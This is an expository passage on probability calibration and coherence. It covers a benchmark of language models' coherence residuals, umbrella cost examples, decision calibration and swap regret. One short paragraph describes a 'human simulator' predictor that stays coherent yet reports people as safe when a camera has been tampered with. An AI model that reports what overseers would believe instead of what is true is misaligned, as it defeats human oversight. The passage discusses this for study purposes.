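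Coherence also lets frequencies constrain the probability of something unobservable. Suppose y occurs in 62% of similar cases, and its probability is 0.9 if z is true and 0.2 if z is false. Then z must be true in (0.62 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or 60%, of them. But nobody can check those conditional probabilities by counting, because z is never observed. Another forecaster might say 0.7 for z, 0.8 for y if z is true and 0.2 if it is false, which also gives 0.62. Both forecasters are coherent and calibrated on y. Other effects of z might show which is right, but if two causal models give the same probabilities for everything observable, data can't change their relative odds from the prior.

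Well-calibrated forecasts still need coherence tests, because probabilities that are each accurate for their own class of cases can contradict one another, as van Fraassen's forecasts of snow and precipitation did. Language models make similar errors. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a model built to answer questions with probabilities, on 160 items with three possible labels each. They asked separately whether a label applied and whether it did not. The sum of Jev's two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, the average difference was 0.122 when it wrote out its probabilities and 0.293 when the researchers read them from its first token. With the second method, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

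### Seven models and a hidden cause

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, applied the law of total probability to cases where a model must infer something hidden, much as LawZero's Predictor would. In one item, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and others careless, and the model sees how accurate each source's checked reports have been. One source is a gazette, and the records give a correct probability of 0.258 that it is careful. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if the gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is 0.307.

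Potash put each question to the model in a separate conversation so it could not adjust one answer to fit another. Other items asked the model to diagnose a faulty machine or judge a claim made up of several parts, and some described probabilities only in words such as "usually". Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. The residual is the difference in log-odds between the direct answer and the answer calculated from the parts. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points. Answers of 0.75 and 0.62 give a residual of about 0.61.

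Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate lasting inconsistency from answers that vary with the wording. He could calculate the correct probability for every item, so he could also measure errors. The table gives all results in log-odds.

| Model | Average residual | Residual that persists across wordings | Average error if residual is at most 0.1 | Average error if residual is over 0.5 (cases) |
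|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.56 (2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.65 (4) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.75 (16) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 1.15 (20) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 1.68 (25) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.85 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.89 (32) |

The two most coherent models had average residuals of less than two percentage points. GLM and Gemini had the same average residual, but much more of Gemini's persisted when the wording changed, so asking Gemini again and averaging the answers would not remove its inconsistency. The persistent residual can exceed the average because it gives extra weight to large gaps and comes from a smaller set of questions. Estimates of the persistent residual are rough, and only those for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku are clearly above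 zero.

Every model made larger errors where its residual was larger, so a large residual was a useful warning. This is partly automatic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The residual doesn't show which answer to trust, however. When the two answers conflicted, the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini, and the calculated answer was usually worse for Haiku and DeepSeek. Scientist AI would sometimes calculate answers in this way, by averaging over hidden explanations, but these models' calculated answers were closer to the truth than their direct answers in fewer than half of all cases. None of the models had LawZero's training, which is meant to penalize inconsistencies between the two answers.

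### Coherent and wrong

Even with residuals of 0.1 or less, the models' average errors ranged from 0.21 to 0.41, or about 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. Part of this error comes from how the models turned words like "usually" into numbers. But a model can also misjudge the hidden cause and then reason consistently from its mistake. If the correct probability of z is 0.6 and a forecaster says 0.1, then conditional probabilities for y of 0.9 with z and 0.2 without it lead to a coherent forecast of 0.27, far below the correct 0.62.

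For real events, coherence predicts accuracy better on some tests than on others. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, compared forecasters on ten coherence tests and on questions whose answers were known. On a test of conditional probabilities, the correlation between incoherence and the Brier score was between 0.69 and 0.92, so the less coherent forecasters were generally less accurate. On the test for the law of total probability, the correlation ranged from −0.11 to 0.77, depending on the questions and the measure of incoherence. Adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy one test did not reliably make them more accurate. A forecaster who gives every question 50% passes several of the tests, including the one for the law of total probability.

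The human simulator could pass all of them. It reasons about hidden events within a human's model of the world, and if it makes no mistakes, its probabilities for the people, the cameras and everything off-screen will be consistent with each other. It would still give a 99% probability that the people are safe when someone has tampered with the camera.

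## What a calibrated probability is good for in decisions

People often have to act on a probability before they know the outcome, and they may never learn some outcomes, such as what another person intended. Calibrated probabilities can help them choose between actions and estimate in advance the total losses from their choices. The kind of calibration they need depends on what they stand to gain or lose in each case.

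### When to carry an umbrella

Höltgen gives an example in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 1, getting wet without one has a loss of 3, and the other outcomes have a loss of 0. If the probability of rain is p, the expected loss is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it. These are equal when p is 0.25, so someone who adopts the forecast as their own degree of belief should carry the umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 25%.

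We can try this on the invented record of 200 days from the first section. The forecast was 10% on 100 days, 30% on 40, 50% on 20 and 70% on 40, and within each group it rained on exactly the forecast percentage of days.

| Carry the umbrella when the forecast is | Dry days with the umbrella | Wet days without it | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more (every day) | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| 30% or more | 50 | 10 | 80 |
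| 50% or more | 22 | 22 | 88 |
| 70% | 12 | 32 | 108 |
| Never | 0 | 60 | 180 |

The second row, which uses the 25% threshold, has the lowest loss. The umbrella's owner could have worked out that loss from the forecasts alone. The expected loss is 100 × 0.1 × 3, or 30, for the 100 days without the umbrella and 40 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.3, or 50, for the days with it, which makes 80 in total.

The forecaster who exaggerates says 0% instead of 10% and 90% instead of 70%. With these forecasts, the owner makes the same decisions and still pays 80, but expects to pay only 42. Someone for whom getting wet cost 19 would make worse decisions. Their threshold for carrying the umbrella would be 5%, so they would leave it at home on the 100 days with a forecast of 0%. They would pay 190 for the ten wet days, when carrying the umbrella on all 100 days would have cost 90.

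### Why the totals match

Höltgen proves a general version of this result. Let uᵢ(1) be the utility a person receives in case i if the event occurs, and uᵢ(0) the utility if it does not. A cost of 3 is a utility of −3. With outcomes yᵢ and forecasts pᵢ, the theorem says that

Σ [yᵢuᵢ(1) + (1 − yᵢ)uᵢ(0)] = Σ [pᵢuᵢ(1) + (1 − pᵢ)uᵢ(0)]

The left side is the utility the person actually receives, and the right side is the total expected utility. The theorem holds if the forecasts add up to the number of events on every set of cases with the same uᵢ(1), and on every set with the same uᵢ(0).

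To prove it, subtract the right side from the left. The difference is

Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)uᵢ(1) − Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)uᵢ(0)

In the first sum, the cases where uᵢ(1) is, say, −3 together contribute −3 times the difference between the number of events among them and the sum of their forecasts. That difference is zero by assumption. The same is true for every other value and for the second sum, so the two totals are equal.

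This gives a practical reason to maximise expected utility. If the forecasts meet the condition under two policies, the policy with the higher expected total will also have the higher actual total.

In the umbrella example, the forecasts must be right on average over the days with the umbrella and over the days without it. To compare every threshold, we need this to hold above and below each one. Calibration given the output is enough, because the days on either side of a threshold form complete groups with the same forecast. The 25% threshold is then the best threshold policy. The stakes within each set need not be equal. If they differ by at most δ, the average utility per case is within δ of the expected average.

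Someone could use a forecast without a threshold, for example by carrying an umbrella at 30% and 70% but not at 50%. Gao and colleagues prove that if a calibrated forecast is the only information available, no such rule has a lower expected loss than the right threshold. If the loss is a for a false alarm and b for a missed event, that threshold is a/(a + b). Among cases with forecast p, the average loss is a(1 − p) from acting and bp from not acting, so we can find the better action for each forecast separately. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves the same for any number of outcomes and actions, but stresses that the guarantee holds only on average.

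### Stakes that the forecast ignores

A forecast that is calibrated given its output can still be a poor guide for people whose stakes vary with something it ignores. In the invented climate, the season forecaster gives 30% on every summer day and 50% on every winter day, and is calibrated given the output. Suppose a walker goes out only when the barometer is rising, so the weather on other days doesn't affect them. It rains on 10% of their walking days in summer and 30% in winter. The table shows the cost of 100 summer walks and 100 winter walks, with the same umbrella costs as before.

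| Forecaster | What the walker does | Expected cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season (30% and 50%) | Always carries the umbrella | 120 | 160 |
| Barometer (20% in both seasons) | Never carries it | 120 | 120 |
| Full (10% and 30%) | Carries it only in winter | 100 | 100 |

The season forecaster's probabilities are too high on the days the walker goes out, when the barometer is rising. The errors on falling-barometer days would offset this, but the walker stays at home then. The walker therefore needs forecasts that are calibrated on days with a rising barometer. Höltgen gives wind speed as another example, because it affects how well an umbrella works.

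As the stakes vary more, the forecasts have to be right on smaller sets of cases. If every case has its own stakes, only a perfect forecaster meets this condition. Comparing every possible combination of decisions would also require perfect forecasts, since one combination is carrying an umbrella on exactly the wet days.

### Decision calibration

When there are many possible outcomes, even calibration given the output can require too much data. A program that gave probabilities for seven kinds of skin lesion in steps of 10% would have 8,008 possible forecasts, and an evaluator would need enough patients with each one. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, point out that users typically choose between only a few actions. A hospital that either treats a lesion or leaves it alone sorts its patients into two groups.

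Their condition, decision calibration, starts from a stated set of users with different costs. Each user has a rule, which is to take the action with the lowest expected cost according to the forecast. The forecaster is decision calibrated if

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(f(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(f(X)))]

for every user's costs ℓ and every user's rule δ, as long as both involve the same actions. Here Y is the real outcome and Ŷ is a simulated outcome drawn from the forecast. In words, the average cost that users calculate from the forecasts is the average cost they will actually pay.

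Calibrated forecasts let users budget correctly before they learn any outcomes, which helps a hospital that cannot follow up all its patients. Users also cannot do better by switching to another user's decision rule, because the forecasts correctly estimate the loss from each rule, and the loss from their own is no higher.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, when users have a limited number of actions, the data needed for approximate decision calibration grow only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes. Full calibration requires data that grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. For a yes-or-no event, decision calibration doesn't reduce the data needed, because the forecasts must be right on average above and below every threshold, which makes them calibrated given the output.

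One test of this recalibration method used a neural network that identified skin lesions with about 90% accuracy. For a hospital choosing whether to treat, the actual loss was generally much higher than the network's forecasts implied. After recalibration, the two almost matched. The method also narrowed this gap for 500 randomly generated loss functions with three possible actions, and it slightly reduced the actual losses.

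The definition assumes that losses depend only on the action and the outcome, so it does not help the walker. Computing time is another limitation. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions, although it needs relatively little data.

For forecasts with weaker guarantees, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, look for the decision rule that does best in the worst case the guarantee allows. Suppose the umbrella's owner knows only that the forecasts average 30% and that it rains on 30% of days. It could rain as often on days with a 10% forecast as on other days, so the best worst-case rule is to carry the umbrella every day. Once the forecasts are decision calibrated for the owner, the best worst-case rule is to act on the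 forecast, and this remains true under any stronger form of calibration.

### Swap regret

Computer scientists often describe the same benefits in terms of regret. Swap regret is how much a person could have gained by consistently replacing one action with another, for example by leaving their umbrella at home on every day they carried it. In *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, Roth and Shi (2024) credit Foster and Vohra with showing in 1997 that people who act on calibrated forecasts have no swap regret.

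*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that forecasts are calibrated exactly when nobody who acts on them has swap regret, whatever decision they face. If the forecasts are calibrated, each action was the best one for every forecast that led to it, so no replacement would have helped. If they are miscalibrated, acting on them produces swap regret in at least one decision. For example, someone who had to announce a probability and was penalized by its squared error would have done better to replace each miscalibrated forecast with the observed frequency.

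With only two actions, miscalibration causes a wrong choice only if the forecast and the frequency lie on opposite sides of the decision threshold. The umbrella's owner would lose nothing by trusting The Weather Channel's 20% when the frequency was 5.5%, because both are below the 25% threshold. If it rains on 20% of the days with a 30% forecast, the owner loses an average of 0.8 a day by carrying the umbrella but would lose 0.6 by leaving it at home. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) proves that approximate decision calibration limits swap regret in general, with a bound proportional to the calibration error and the number of actions.

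Keeping everyone's regret low can be easier than becoming calibrated. Roth and Shi construct forecasts of a single quantity for users with a limited number of actions. With these forecasts, the users' total swap regret over T days grows only about as fast as √T, even against an adversary. As described earlier, an adversary can make total calibration error grow faster than √T.

Checking for regret is harder. If every forecast in a sample is different, a user whose loss is the squared error could, with hindsight, have replaced each forecast with its outcome. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would then seem to have caused large regret. Bairaktari and colleagues avoid this by changing how users respond to the forecasts. In the simplest version, users round each forecast before acting on it, so that many cases lead to the same action. With 1,000 cases, they would round to steps of about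 10%.

*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) describes a related remedy, which is to add random noise to the forecast before acting. The earlier model gave 0.499 on wet days and 0.501 on dry ones, so people with a threshold of 0.5 were wrong every day. With noise of up to 0.1 in either direction, they would be wrong on about half the days.

### Is calibration only good for communication?

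Perdomo and Recht (2025) see less value in calibration. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* surveys methods that produce calibrated forecasts by correcting past errors, much like the randomised methods described earlier. They think calibration helps people communicate, because everyone can read a 70% forecast as a frequency, but that otherwise it "doesn't mean much". For example, if a sequence of random bits has equally many ones and zeros, a forecast of 1/2 for every bit is calibrated but essentially useless for making decisions. They add that no algorithm can guarantee that the future will be like the past.

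Höltgen replies that people who act on calibrated forecasts do better than people who act against them, and that even the overall frequency helps people choose the action that suits the more probable outcome. The 200 days support this. A forecaster who always says 30% leads the umbrella's owner to carry it every day, for a total loss of 140. That is much worse than the loss of 80 with the informative forecasts, but better than the loss of 180 if a constant forecast of 10% persuaded the owner never to carry it. Even the random bits can matter to someone deciding whether to pay 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if the next bit is a one.

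He also argues that a calibrated forecaster leads to better decisions than a miscalibrated one that separates the cases equally well. It would be more accurate to say "at least as good", since the exaggerating forecaster led the umbrella's owner to the same decisions as the calibrated one. But a forecaster usually has many users with different stakes, and the exaggerated forecasts would harm some of them.

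A forecaster can stay calibrated and still choose forecasts that serve its own interests. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies forecasters who must be calibrated but want to influence what their audience does. Suppose a company that hires out umbrellas knows exactly which 30 of the next 200 days will be wet. If it announced 100% on those days and 0% on the rest, it would have customers on 30 days. If it instead announced 30% on the wet days and on 70 of the dry ones, and 0% on the other 100, it would have customers on 100 days and its forecasts would still be perfectly calibrated.

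The customers now pay 70 for carrying umbrellas on dry days, whereas with honest forecasts they would have paid nothing. Without any forecast, they would have gone by the overall frequency of 15%, left their umbrellas at home and paid 90. People who act on calibrated forecasts can't do worse on average than by ignoring them, because ignoring a forecast is one way to use it. How much better they do depends on refinement, which Perdomo and Recht find missing from the forecasts of random bits.

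### One grave decision

All these guarantees apply to totals or averages over many cases. Decision calibration gives a guarantee to a hospital, which treats many patients, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the hospital can't use it to promise an individual patient a low expected loss.

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a calibrated 15% risk of an illness that would reduce their utility by 100. Surgery would remove the risk but reduce their utility by 20. Without surgery, each patient's expected loss is 15, so patients who want to maximise expected utility should decline it. If they all decline and the cases are independent, the hospital can expect about 150 patients to fall ill and is almost certain to see fewer than 200. The total loss would then be about 15,000, compared with 20,000 if everyone had surgery. But each patient who declines will lose either nothing or 100, and someone in Angelina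 Jolie's position faces the decision only once, so her loss can't average out over many cases.

Höltgen suggests that we should judge policies instead of single acts. A good decision can turn out badly, and in law and ethics we often judge decisions by the reasons behind them. Judging policies makes sense for the hospital, which applies the same policy repeatedly, but the patient may never face a comparable choice. The philosopher C. S. Peirce argued in 1878 that reasoning with probabilities requires us to care about the whole community as well as our own fate. On that view, the patient should accept the policy that is best for all 1,000, which is a lot to ask of someone deciding about her own body.

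Representation theorems, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, provide another argument for maximising expected utility besides the long run. They show that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if they were maximising expected utility, even in a decision they make only once. But the theorems don't show that the person's probabilities match any frequencies, and not everyone accepts the conditions. The encyclopedia's 2022 entry on rivals to expected utility lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory.

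Another answer, which Höltgen thinks may be sensible, is to be more cautious when a decision is grave and won't be repeated. Simeone analyses one cautious rule, which is to set a probability, such as 90%, find the result that each action has at least that chance of matching or beating, and choose the action for which that result is best. Without surgery, the patient has only an 85% chance of avoiding the loss of 100, which is below 90%, so under this rule she should have the surgery. With a probability of 80% instead, she should decline it. The calibrated forecast doesn't determine which probability she should set.

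She could also doubt the forecast and treat her risk as lying somewhere between 10% and 25%. Her expected cost without surgery is then between 10 and 25, and if she wants to limit the worst of these, she should choose the surgery at 20. Höltgen extends his theorem to such intervals. If the number of events on each set with equal stakes lies between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones, we can calculate a range for the total utility. (His formula takes the lowest utility from the lower probabilities, which is correct only for welcome events. For an illness, we have to use the upper ones.)

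If all 1,000 patients were this cautious, they would together pay about 5,000 more than if they all declined. So a hospital setting a policy and a patient choosing once can reasonably make different decisions from the same calibrated 15% probability.
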